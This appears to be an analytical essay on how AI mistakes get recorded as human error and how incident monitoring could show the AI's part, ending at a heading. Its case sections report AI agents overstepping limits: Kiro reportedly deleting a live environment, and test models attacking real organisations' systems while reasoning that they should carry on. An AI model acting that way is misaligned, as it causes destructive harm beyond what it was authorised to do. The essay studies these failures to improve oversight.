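# AI errors recorded as human errors: how incident monitoring misses them and what would reveal them

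## Background: how an AI's mistake comes to carry a person's name

Incident monitoring means collecting reports of harm and near misses to learn what went wrong and how often. This is harder with AI because much of what AI systems produce at work reaches others through a person, such as a clerk who sends the email, a doctor who signs the note, or a programmer who adds the code to the product. If the AI made a mistake, the records may show only the person's name. Counts of AI incidents would then understate how often AI failed.

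An AI's mistake can be recorded as a person's without anybody hiding anything. In an invented example, a customer of a company that leases coffee machines to offices writes to ask what it would cost to end the lease a year early. An AI assistant in the company's email program searches the price documents and drafts a reply giving the fee as $180. That is the fee for a smaller machine, and the correct fee is $480. Maria, who handles the inbox, has forty messages waiting. She skims the draft, adds the customer's name to the greeting and sends it. The customer ends the lease, receives a bill for $480 and complains. A colleague in the complaints team opens the sent message, sees Maria's name under it and finds that the figure doesn't match the price list. The complaint log has a menu of causes (billing system, delivery, staff error, other), and the colleague picks "staff error". The company refunds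 $300, and Maria's manager asks her to take more care with figures.

The entry isn't false, since Maria did send a wrong figure. But if she had written the reply herself and misread the price list, the sent message, the complaint and the entry would have been the same. Anyone who later counts the company's errors can't tell whether Maria or the assistant made the mistake, and so can't learn that the assistant mixes up two machines, which it may be doing in every other inbox at the company.

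### The terms

The $180 was an *AI-origin error*, a mistake that first appeared in an AI system's output or action, regardless of who later approved it. (People disagree about whether a mistake that a person approved still counts as the AI's; the term refers only to where it first appeared.) It became a *passed-on error* when Maria sent the email without removing it. Pressing send was her *sign-off*, the act by which a person adopts a piece of work as their own. Signing a clinical note and committing code (adding it to a project's recorded history) are also sign-offs.

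The *catch rate* is the share of AI-origin errors that human review removes. Suppose the assistant puts a wrong figure into 40 drafts in a month and the staff correct 30 of them. The catch rate is 75%, and 10 customers get a wrong figure.

Maria skimmed partly because she had forty messages waiting. The rest of the explanation may be *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. The European Union's AI Act names this bias in its provision on human oversight, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provision requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that helps the people overseeing them stay aware of the bias. A plain email assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

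*Provenance* is information on where each part of a piece of work came from and how it changed. The provenance of Maria's email would show that the fee came unedited from the assistant's draft and that Maria wrote the greeting. A *log* is a record that a system makes automatically at the time of an event. The company's complaint log is not a log in this sense, because a colleague wrote the entry afterwards from the evidence that remained. If the email program had saved the draft before Maria edited it, that would have been a log, and anyone could have worked out the provenance by comparing the draft with the final email.

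The word *incident* is less settled. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use it both for events that caused harm and for *near misses*, which could have caused harm but did not. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, uses "AI incidents" only for actual harms and calls potential dangers "AI hazards". The broader sense is more useful here. If Maria had spotted the $180 and corrected it, that would have been a near miss, and almost certainly nobody would have recorded it.

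Monitoring that records only harmful incidents could leave out most incidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, though it is unknown whether AI drafting follows the same pattern. Every error that a reviewer catches is at most a near miss, so a monitoring system that leaves out near misses cannot show what share of errors reviewers catch. According to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, although mature high-risk industries run such systems routinely.

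*Exposure* is the amount of AI use in which an error could have occurred. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) calls it "the opportunity for harm to occur". Ten wrong figures in a month is a poor record for 200 drafts but a good one for 20,000. Extrapolating from figures that OpenAI had published, the paper estimates that conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a US user, or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But conversations in which users sought support on those subjects rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of bad responses fell from roughly 60% to 33% even though their number rose. The inputs are rough, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures.

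### What incident monitoring is for, and how reports arrive

According to Sidhu and colleagues, monitoring is meant to detect incidents and preserve enough technical and organisational context for someone to find the cause. Wei and Heim distinguish between using the results for learning, to stop a failure from recurring, and for accountability, to make someone answer for it. They note that few systems manage both, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer reports. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 AI risk and safety professionals in early 2026 and found that they consistently wanted to know which harms are increasing. For any of this to work, the report has to show the AI's part, because nobody will repair the assistant's price search if the entry only describes Maria's carelessness.

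An *incident database* is a collection of reports of harm or near-harm. Reports reach one in three main ways.

Some incident reporting is mandatory. The AI Act, for instance, requires companies to report "serious incidents", such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights protections. The law is taking effect in stages, and the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2028 as the date of full effect.

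Others are voluntary. The most commonly cited model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States, to which pilots, controllers and others in the industry report their own mistakes and close calls. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim put the total at more than two million reports since 1975. They also describe a railway system modeled on it that only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined, so the design doesn't guarantee that people will report.

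The remaining source is the news. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes "citizen reporting" by the public, journalists and watchdog groups. For AI, this is mostly press coverage. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, where editors sort them into incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to pick incidents out of a news feed. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor.

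Maria's email would reach neither. A $300 refund is not legally a serious incident, no journalist will write about it, and the one person who investigated it believes that no AI was involved. Customers usually complain to the seller. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, and 10% reported it to a government agency. The complaint therefore stays in the company's files, and Dixon and Frase explicitly exclude customer complaints and internal help-desk tickets from their definition of incident reporting.

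Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public database as a funnel. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's scope. The customer noticed the wrong fee at once, but nobody recognised it as an AI failure. When a chatbot insults a customer in public, recognition is easy because nobody doubts that a machine produced the words.

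Incident databases also miss cases for other reasons. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures, lists reliance on media coverage among its limitations, because the databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI systems, warns that individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It notes that public attention to AI raises the count, but judges that underreporting "heavily dominates". Both points apply to events that someone could recognise as AI failures, whereas the coffee-machine error is lost before the press has a chance to cover it.

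This sequence hardly matters for a $300 refund, but it would matter for a drug dose in a clinical note or a security flaw in a payment system.

### The argument in five steps

1. AI drafts contain consequential errors.
2. Human reviewers pass some of those errors on.
3. The record of what went wrong names the human.
4. Nobody can recover the AI's part later.
5. So incident counts understate how often AI fails.

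The first four statements are premises, and any of them could be true in one workplace and false in another. The undercount would exist even if the fourth were false, but an investigator could then use the old records to correct the count.

Testing premise 1 requires examining drafts before a person has changed them, because review removes some errors and may add others. Experts would compare each draft with a trusted reference, such as the price list or a recording of the consultation, and grade the errors by the harm they could do. Surveys provide weak evidence at best. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) found that 56% of employees who use AI had made mistakes in their work because of it; 25% said this happened rarely and 31% sometimes or more often. These figures count people rather than drafts and include cases where the AI was right and the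 person misread it. The fieldwork also ended in January 2025, several generations of models ago.

Premise 2 requires a measured catch rate. Researchers can plant known errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers remove, or they can compare saved drafts with the versions people sent. In the same survey, 66% said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, while about half said they regularly engage critically with it. Neither figure is a catch rate, since a person who approves a correct draft without checking it passes on no error.

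The natural test of premise 3 is to trace errors known to be the AI's into the records and see what cause is given on the form. Such errors are hard to find because identifying them takes a saved draft or an honest colleague, and it is uncertain how honest colleagues are. University of Melbourne and KPMG report that 57% of employees had used AI in non-transparent ways, which included presenting AI content as their own or avoiding revealing that they had used it. The university's press release, Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), replaced "or" with "and", which overstates the finding. More recent figures suggest greater openness. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit*, reported that the share of working American adults who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from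 48.7% to 32.5% in a year, based on a survey of 2,037 people. The survey comes from WalkMe, a software vendor, and asked a different question from the Melbourne study, so the two results do not form a trend.

Even if Maria had told anyone who asked that the assistant wrote the email, the closest option on her colleague's menu would still have been "staff error". A form can offer more precise options. The OECD's reporting framework, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, lists overreliance and human error as separate categories.

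A trial could test premise 4 directly by giving investigators the records that normally survive, withholding the logs, asking which errors began with an AI, and checking their answers against the logs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public incident databases lack activity logs, details of the system and information about the tools it used. This supports a weaker premise than premise 4, because the companies that build and run AI systems can collect such data on their own products. Perhaps outsiders cannot recover the AI's part in an error but the vendor can, for as long as it keeps the files.

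Some people blame AI for their own mistakes, and every such case adds to the count of AI failures. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, complained to Lichtenberg of a double standard in which an AI that errs 1% of the time gets all the attention, while people err 10% of the time. He sells AI software, but the effect he describes is plausible and would reduce the undercount. Incident counts understate AI failure only if they miss more errors than they wrongly include, and the size of any shortfall depends on the catch rate and on how often records name the AI.

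### Drafting with an AI and supervising an agent

In the example, Maria had the text in front of her and could have stopped it. Suppose a year later the company gives her an AI agent, a system that carries out a whole task through a series of actions, and connects it to her mailbox and the billing system. The agent reads the customer's question, quotes $180, and closes the lease when the customer agrees. At the end of the day, Maria gets a summary that reads "61 enquiries answered." Every reply is signed with her name, and the billing system lists her account as the one that closed the lease.

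A person who drafts with AI signs off on the draft before anyone uses it, but a person who supervises an agent gives it general permission beforehand and may check a reply only after the customer has read it. The catch rate for actions that nobody reviews in time is zero, however careful the supervisor is, and it rises only if the company holds some actions for approval. Maria's name in the record also no longer shows that she even saw the email, as it once did.

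It is harder to predict whether the AI's part can be recovered. An agent works by sending instructions to other software, and a system can log each one, so an agent may leave a fuller trail than a draft that the sender overwrites, provided somebody keeps the logs. Sidhu and colleagues warn that existing agents' memory systems may not support tracing and investigation, and that the companies deploying AI cannot always monitor the context window, the text the model worked from when it acted. The trail's usefulness also depends a good deal on whether the agent has its own account. If it logs in as Maria, the billing system's log will record that she closed a lease at an exact time, even though she never looked at it.

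## When an error counts as the AI's, the person's or both

Suppose Maria's company had saved the assistant's draft, so that nobody disputed how the $180 got into her email. Her colleagues could still argue about whose error it was, because people decide this in at least three ways and seldom say which they are using.

Under the *origin test*, an error belongs to whoever or whatever first produced it. The assistant wrote $180, so the error is the AI's. This test alone defines the term "AI-origin error".

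Under the *counterfactual test*, an error belongs to everything it would not have happened without. The test compares what happened with an alternative, and there are two obvious ones here. Without the assistant, Maria would probably have looked up the fee and found $480. With the assistant and an attentive reviewer, the $180 would never have reached the customer. Either change would have prevented the error, so it counts as both the AI's and Maria's.

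Under the *last-opportunity test*, an error belongs to whoever had the last chance to stop it, in this case Maria. Her colleague in complaints applied this test, probably without thinking about it, by choosing "staff error" from the menu.

### What each test can measure

The choice of test changes the monthly error count. In the earlier example, staff corrected 30 of the assistant's 40 wrong drafts in a month, and 10 reached customers. Suppose the assistant wrote 1,000 drafts that month, and staff writing 1,000 replies by hand would have quoted a wrong fee in 10 of them. The 10 errors that reached customers are all AI errors by the origin test and all staff errors by the last-opportunity test. If the counterfactual test is applied to the month as a whole, the assistant added no errors, because 10 customers would have received a wrong fee without it.

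A manager deciding whether to keep the assistant needs the counterfactual comparison, while the engineers who maintain its price search need the origin count. The engineers would learn even more from the 30 drafts that staff corrected.

The last-opportunity count is of little use for measuring AI failure. When a person reviews an AI's work, that person always has the last opportunity to catch a mistake, so the error is counted as human whether the AI gets one draft in a thousand wrong or one in three. The same test would attribute most crashes with Tesla's Autopilot engaged to the driver, who should have been watching the road. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, observes in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* that when a system has human operators, they are the most likely to be blamed. Her example is the coupling of railway carriages by hand, which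 killed about 16,000 American workers in seven years of the late nineteenth century. Managers blamed the deaths on worker error until the law ended coupling by hand.

### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

A public dispute between Amazon and the Financial Times shows how much can depend on the test. In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, stopped working. The newspaper reported on the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to the summary in GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon makes and sells, change a system. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment" (the set-up in which the service ran), and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for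 AI-Caused Outage on Humans* adds that Kiro's changes normally need two people's approval, but in this case the agent had the permissions of the engineer it was working with and could make the change without anyone's approval.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It said that the outage affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. Amazon called the involvement of AI a "coincidence" and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said that someone had set up a role (a set of permissions) wrongly, and that the same thing could have happened with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, unless users configure it otherwise. The spokesperson said the engineer's role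 had broader permissions than expected, which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

In line with its diagnosis, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers depend on. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had hit AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

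This argument is stronger than the headlines suggested. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at another company, similarly said in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that nobody should have that much access without peer review, with or without AI. But TechTarget also noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment, so this central claim rests on anonymous sources.

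If the claim is true, there were two mistakes. Somebody gave a role too many permissions, and the agent later chose to delete a live environment. By the origin test, the permissions were a human error and the deletion was an AI error. Amazon's statement is about the permissions, and the newspaper's story is about the deletion. "User error" fairly describes the permissions, but "not AI" doesn't follow, because a human error in the permissions doesn't rule out an AI error in the deletion.

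Under the counterfactual test, the permissions were clearly a cause, since a narrower role would have blocked the deletion or sent it to someone for approval. Whether the agent was also a cause depends on what an engineer would have done in its place. Amazon argues that a person could have done the same, and Gizmodo accepts this but replies that no person did. Neither offers evidence of what a person *would* have done, which is what the test depends on. Amazon could supply some by counting how often engineers delete live environments by hand, per thousand repairs, and how often Kiro does. "Coincidence" would be a reasonable word if the two rates were about equal, but it would be wrong if Kiro's rate were ten times higher, even though everything Amazon said about permissions was right.

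The last-opportunity test is awkward to apply here because, according to the newspaper's sources, engineers let the agent resolve the problem without intervening. If so, nobody was in a position to stop the deletion when it happened, and the last human opportunity came earlier, when someone set the permissions or let the agent start.

The distinction matters most to Kiro's users outside Amazon. Peer review protects Amazon's production systems, but customers who run Kiro under their own permissions would want to know whether the agent tends to delete things.

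Amazon made a similar distinction a few weeks later, after outages on its shopping website in March 2026. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI". If the wiki page was correct when it was written, the mistake of treating it as current first appeared in the AI's output. If the page was always wrong, the tool passed on an existing mistake, much as Maria passed on the $180. "Unrelated" is hard to defend in either case, because the engineer got the bad advice from the AI tool.

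Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report on the document prepared for the meeting about these outages. According to the report, an early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting. The deletion may have corrected a mistake, since Amazon insists that only one incident fit that description. But anyone who later reads the final document won't see that GenAI was ever listed as a factor.

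### Anthropic's two classifications

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed how it classified a similar mixture of human and machine mistakes. The company tests how well its models can carry out cyberattacks in exercises that should be sealed off from the internet. In some tests, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and the model broke into the systems of real organisations.

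In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic judged the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic reasoned, much as Amazon had, that people had made the mistake in the set-up and the models had acted on what those people told them. The report also listed precautions that Anthropic and its testing partner could have taken, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time.

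Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The company still called the misconfiguration the "proximate cause" and still believed that the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. But it now held that the misconfiguration had "exposed a second failure", in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were willing to take harmful actions to finish a task.

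The July judgement relied on the models' written reasoning, which often described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic later said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what it wrote. For the September assessment, researchers restarted the models from points in the recorded incidents and altered the evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often once researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model had stopped on its own during the real incident, which the July report described as encouraging, but it usually carried on when researchers re-ran it.

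The researchers also tested several models in a simulation of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The set-up was the same for each model, so the model's behaviour contributed to the outcome. The open connection also contributed, because without it the models could not have reached anyone.

Investigators usually have to imagine the counterfactual because they can't put Maria back in front of the same forty messages, but they can rerun a model hundreds of times if someone kept the transcript. The 30% may not apply to real systems, however, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the replication. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, although it has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.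 Still, Anthropic has much better evidence for its conclusion than Amazon has published about Kiro, though a short outage in a billing tool would hardly have justified a comparable investigation.

### A wrong prompt, a bad edit, an omission and a misreading

In the AWS and Anthropic cases, the AI took a harmful action that people had made possible. Everyday drafting also produces errors that are harder to classify as the AI's, the person's or both.

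Suppose Maria wrongly tells the assistant that the customer leases the smaller machine, and the draft gives the correct fee for that machine. The error comes from Maria's prompt, though the assistant may have had a chance to catch it if the customer's message named the larger machine. An error that follows a vague prompt is harder to classify. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* treats an unclear task as a factor in the agent's context and a misunderstood request as an error in the agent's processing. It lets an investigator record both for the same incident.

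Now suppose the draft has the correct fee, $480, but Maria remembers it as $180 and changes it. The error is hers by all three tests, unless she got $180 from an earlier AI draft. Again, a reviewer could tell her mistake from the assistant's only by checking the saved draft.

An omission can be traced to its origin only if there is a standard for what the reply should have contained. Suppose the draft gives the right fee but leaves out the rule that the customer must return the machine within 14 days, and nobody notices. No sentence in the email is wrong, but if the company's rules require the deadline, the mistake originated in the draft. Maria was less likely to catch this than the $180, because nothing on the screen would have prompted her to look. The AI made a difference if she used to include the deadline, for example by pasting in a template that contained it.

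Finally, the person may misread a correct draft. The assistant lists both fees in a cramped table, and Maria reads the wrong line to the customer over the phone. The error originates with Maria, but a clearer table might have prevented it. If the record included only her misreading, nobody would have a reason to change the layout.

### The objection from systems safety

Safety researchers have known about errors of this kind since the Second World War, when the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis studied crash landings of the B-17 bomber. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) recounts that he found identical switches for the flaps and the landing gear next to each other, and that busy pilots retracted the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to one control and a wedge to the other, and that kind of "pilot error" virtually disappeared.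 By the origin test, each of those errors was the pilot's, but retraining pilots would have been the wrong remedy.

Some researchers conclude from such cases that dividing errors into human and machine is a mistake. Erik Hollnagel questioned as early as 1983 whether human error exists as a distinct phenomenon. Dekker calls it a "deeply problematic category", partly because people use the label sometimes for a judgement and sometimes for a cause, a process or an effect. On this view, as Read and colleagues explain it, people and technology interact so closely in a complex system that investigators cannot attribute an accident to one component and have to examine how the interactions failed.

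In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson argues that people at work rarely follow written procedures exactly, so after an accident an investigator can nearly always find a rule that somebody broke. She thinks this helps to explain why investigations attribute 70% to 80% of accidents to operators. Her example is the 1995 crash of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia. The official report named four causes, all failings of the crew. One was that the pilots did not go back to basic radio navigation when the flight computer became confusing and took up too much of their attention. The computer had dropped intermediate points from the display and used names that differed from those on the charts, but the report listed these facts only as "contributory factors". Leveson sees no reason to treat them differently from the causes. In a later lawsuit, a jury held the airline 75% responsible,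 the supplier of the navigation data 17% and the maker of the computer 8%. She accepts that such a split may settle who pays, but calls it arbitrary and of no help in preventing future accidents.

These critics disagree with one another. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) calls Hollnagel's alternative, which focuses on how work normally goes right, "a giant step backward" and accuses him of attacking a straw man. Read and colleagues describe the wider debate as unresolved after more than thirty years.

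Their shared objection is convincing against any form with a single box for the cause, including the menu at Maria's company, but less convincing against a record of where a wrong figure first appeared. An investigator can record that the assistant wrote "$180" and also that Maria had too many messages, the price documents were badly laid out and the company had too few staff. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which draws on this systems tradition, already lists excessive access to tools and a flawed decision by the agent as separate possible factors, so the AWS outage could be recorded under both.

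Two parts of the objection still apply when the contributions have separate fields. First, the Cali report listed the computer's faults separately, but under a heading that made them look secondary, and a "main cause" field on a form would encourage the same treatment. Second, Leveson compares much human work to steering a boat, a continuous series of corrections in which it is hard to pick out one decision as the error. If a person and an AI pass a document back and forth twenty times, there may be no clear point where a mistake began.

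### A coding scheme with three fields

A workable form would give each *error* its own line, so that one incident can have several lines, each with three fields.

- **Origin** is where the mistake first appeared: an AI's output or action, a person, source material, a mixture, or unknown.
- **Chance to catch** covers who or what could have removed the error before it had an effect, what they could see at the time, and whether they removed it. Workload and confusing layouts belong here.
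- **Release** is the act that put the error into use. It may be a person's sign-off on that particular item, or an action that an agent took under permission given in advance.

The form has no field for the main cause and no percentages. It also leaves out who ought to answer for the error, which is a separate question. The cases above would look like this, taking the newspaper's account of the AWS outage as true:

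| Error | Origin | Chance to catch | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's $180 | AI draft | Maria, who skimmed the draft | Maria sent the email |
| AWS: role too broad | Person | Unknown | Someone put the role into use |
| AWS: environment deleted | AI action | A second approver, but the agent needed no approval | Agent acted with the engineer's permissions |
| Amazon shop: outdated advice | AI output or source material | The engineer | The engineer followed the advice |
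| Anthropic: connection left open | Person | Anthropic and its partner, who missed it | Tests began |
| Anthropic: real systems attacked | AI action | Anyone monitoring the logs in real time | Model acted during the test |
| Wrong machine in the prompt | Person | Possibly the assistant, then Maria | Maria sent the email |
| Correct fee changed to $180 | Person | Nobody after Maria's edit | Maria sent the email |
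| Return deadline left out | AI draft | Maria, with nothing on screen to prompt her | Maria sent the email |
| Correct draft misread | Person | Nobody after the misreading | Maria told the customer |

If the record has a separate line for each error, Amazon and the Financial Times could both be right about the outage, because each described a different error. Anyone measuring how often AI fails can count the lines with an AI origin, including those where a person had the last chance to catch the error. They can calculate the catch rate from the chance-to-catch field, but only if staff also record the errors they removed. The release field separates errors that a person approved from those that no person saw.

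Coders will sometimes disagree, as they might over the outdated wiki. A company could measure how often by having two people code the same cases independently. Filling in three fields also takes time, and few companies would spend it on a $300 refund, so coding a sample of complaints may be more realistic than coding all of them.

The form can't show where an error came from if nobody kept the evidence. With only the sent email, Maria's colleague could fill in the release field but would have to enter "unknown" for the origin. That would stop the company from counting the $180 as Maria's own mistake, but it would not add the error to any count of AI failures.

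## Causing an error and answering for it

Maria's company refunded the customer $300, although no manager had seen her email. Employers normally have to answer for what their staff do at work, so someone who had no part in causing an error may have to put it right. The three-field form therefore leaves out responsibility.

The law has separate terms for causing a harm and answering for it. Avery explains in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* that American courts look first for the *factual cause*, using the counterfactual test of whether the harm would have happened without it. That test is too broad on its own, because it makes a murderer's mother a factual cause of the murder for having given birth to the murderer. Courts then look for the *proximate cause*, the factual cause that someone ought to answer for, by considering whether the harm was foreseeable,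 what else intervened and sometimes public policy. A court that holds a driver liable has picked one cause out of many, and the others may also have made a difference.

The person nearest the outcome often has to answer for an error because somebody assigned them the responsibility in advance. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and that wording stayed the same for decades while autopilots took over more of the flying. A person can also explain, apologise, pay or lose a licence, which a program can't. The nearest person is also easy to find. Maria's name is at the bottom of the email, whereas finding whoever built the assistant's price lookup might take weeks and lead to a dozen engineers at another company. These are decent reasons for making someone answer for an error, but they aren't evidence of what caused it.

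People still confuse causing an error with answering for it. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser that Avery recounts, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving the receptionist without one to write down a message. Only the assistant was allowed to take pens. Participants said that the professor had caused the shortage and the assistant had not. If people in offices judge the same way, a colleague who thinks Maria was careless will tend to record her as the cause.

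### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She uses the term for cases where people, by accident or by design, misattribute responsibility for an action to someone who had limited control over the system's behaviour.

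One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water, and the reactor shut itself down as it should. A relief valve then opened and jammed, and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer how much water was in the reactor from the level in a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

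Within two weeks, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the plant running.

Her other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the junior pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Lowering the nose corrects a stall, but the aircraft was by then at such an extreme angle that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. French investigators listed the system's feedback among the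 causes, along with the crew's training and responses. American news reports led with the pilots, and CNN mentioned only late in its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish also points out a less visible mechanism in the rules for certifying autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed under the rules. The same would apply to an email assistant sold on the condition that users check every draft. When it writes $180, it has still performed as described, so the failure counts as Maria's.

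Elish chose cases that illustrate the idea and did not measure how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the New York Times headline blamed a "Computer Mistake". The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident, and she limits her argument to perceptions of blame, mostly American ones, not legal liability.

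The operators and pilots did make mistakes, and official investigators recorded much of the machine's part in both accidents. Most of the omissions were in the news coverage. That is a problem for incident databases built from news, but it is less relevant to Maria's complaint log, which no journalist will read.

### Experiments with cars and judges

Experiments can show whether people blame humans more than machines for the same mistake. Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake, and either could be a person or a machine.

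When only one of the two drivers made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, and it made no reliable difference whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, with the main driver heading for the pedestrian and the second failing to step in, participants blamed the human more. The gap was about 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first two experiments, 11 points when people read realistic news articles about the crash, and 2.6 points in the last experiment, which used a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. I would not put much weight on the 17-point gap, because the best sample gave the smallest effect.

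Participants blamed the machine less when there was a human in the car at all. They rated its blame at about 76 when it drove alone and about 60 when a human was supposed to be watching it. They did not consistently blame whoever had the last chance to act. The supervised car is the closest case to an assistant whose drafts a person approves, and the reason for its lower rating is still unknown.

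Avery found a much larger effect, which he calls "fumble bias", in small samples of Americans eligible for jury service. Thirty people read about sixteen accidents in which a car's AI had handed control to the driver before the crash. They rated fault from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), and the average was 12.5. The average was similar when other groups compared the driver with the AI's developers (12.5) or the company behind it (15.4). In some of the accidents, the driver had held the wheel for half an hour or more, so blaming the driver was reasonable. But the average stayed below 28 even for the accidents that suggested the AI was at fault.

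His second set-up has a better control. A judge follows a recommendation to set bail at $40,000 when $5,000 would have been more usual, the defendant stays in jail, and the charges are later dropped. Among 130 participants, the average was 37.6 when an AI had made the recommendation, again leaning towards blaming the human, and 46.8, close to an even split, when a human expert had made it. In a follow-up with 80 people, those who first read a paragraph about how badly people perform when they take over from machines averaged 49.4, against 38.3 for those who did not, so the explanation removed the bias, at least in that sample.

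The most worrying result for incident records comes from Avery, who asked 35 people separately about fault, blame, legal liability and factual cause. The question about factual cause defined it as an action without which the event would not have happened, yet the answers were statistically indistinguishable. A sample that small could miss a modest difference, but staff asked "what caused this?" on a form may well give their opinions about whose fault it was. Asking where the wrong figure first appeared leaves less room for such opinions.

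Other experiments point the opposite way. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants judged a case involving a user and an AI system. On average, they rated the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the outcome, with similar ratings for blame (78 and 45). Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, studied messages written with AI help and applied Elish's phrase to the AI instead of the human. When a conversation went badly, people shifted some of the responsibility from their human partner to the AI. The findings came from 113 students, according to Inverse's *A.I. is about to put a whole new spin on virtual communication*.

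So people don't always blame the human. The difference is plausibly because a safety driver or a judge has an explicit duty to oversee the machine, while someone using suggested replies in a chat does not. Maria's job is closer to the judge's. People can shift blame to an AI only if they know it took part, and Maria's customer didn't know.

### Doctors in front of mock juries

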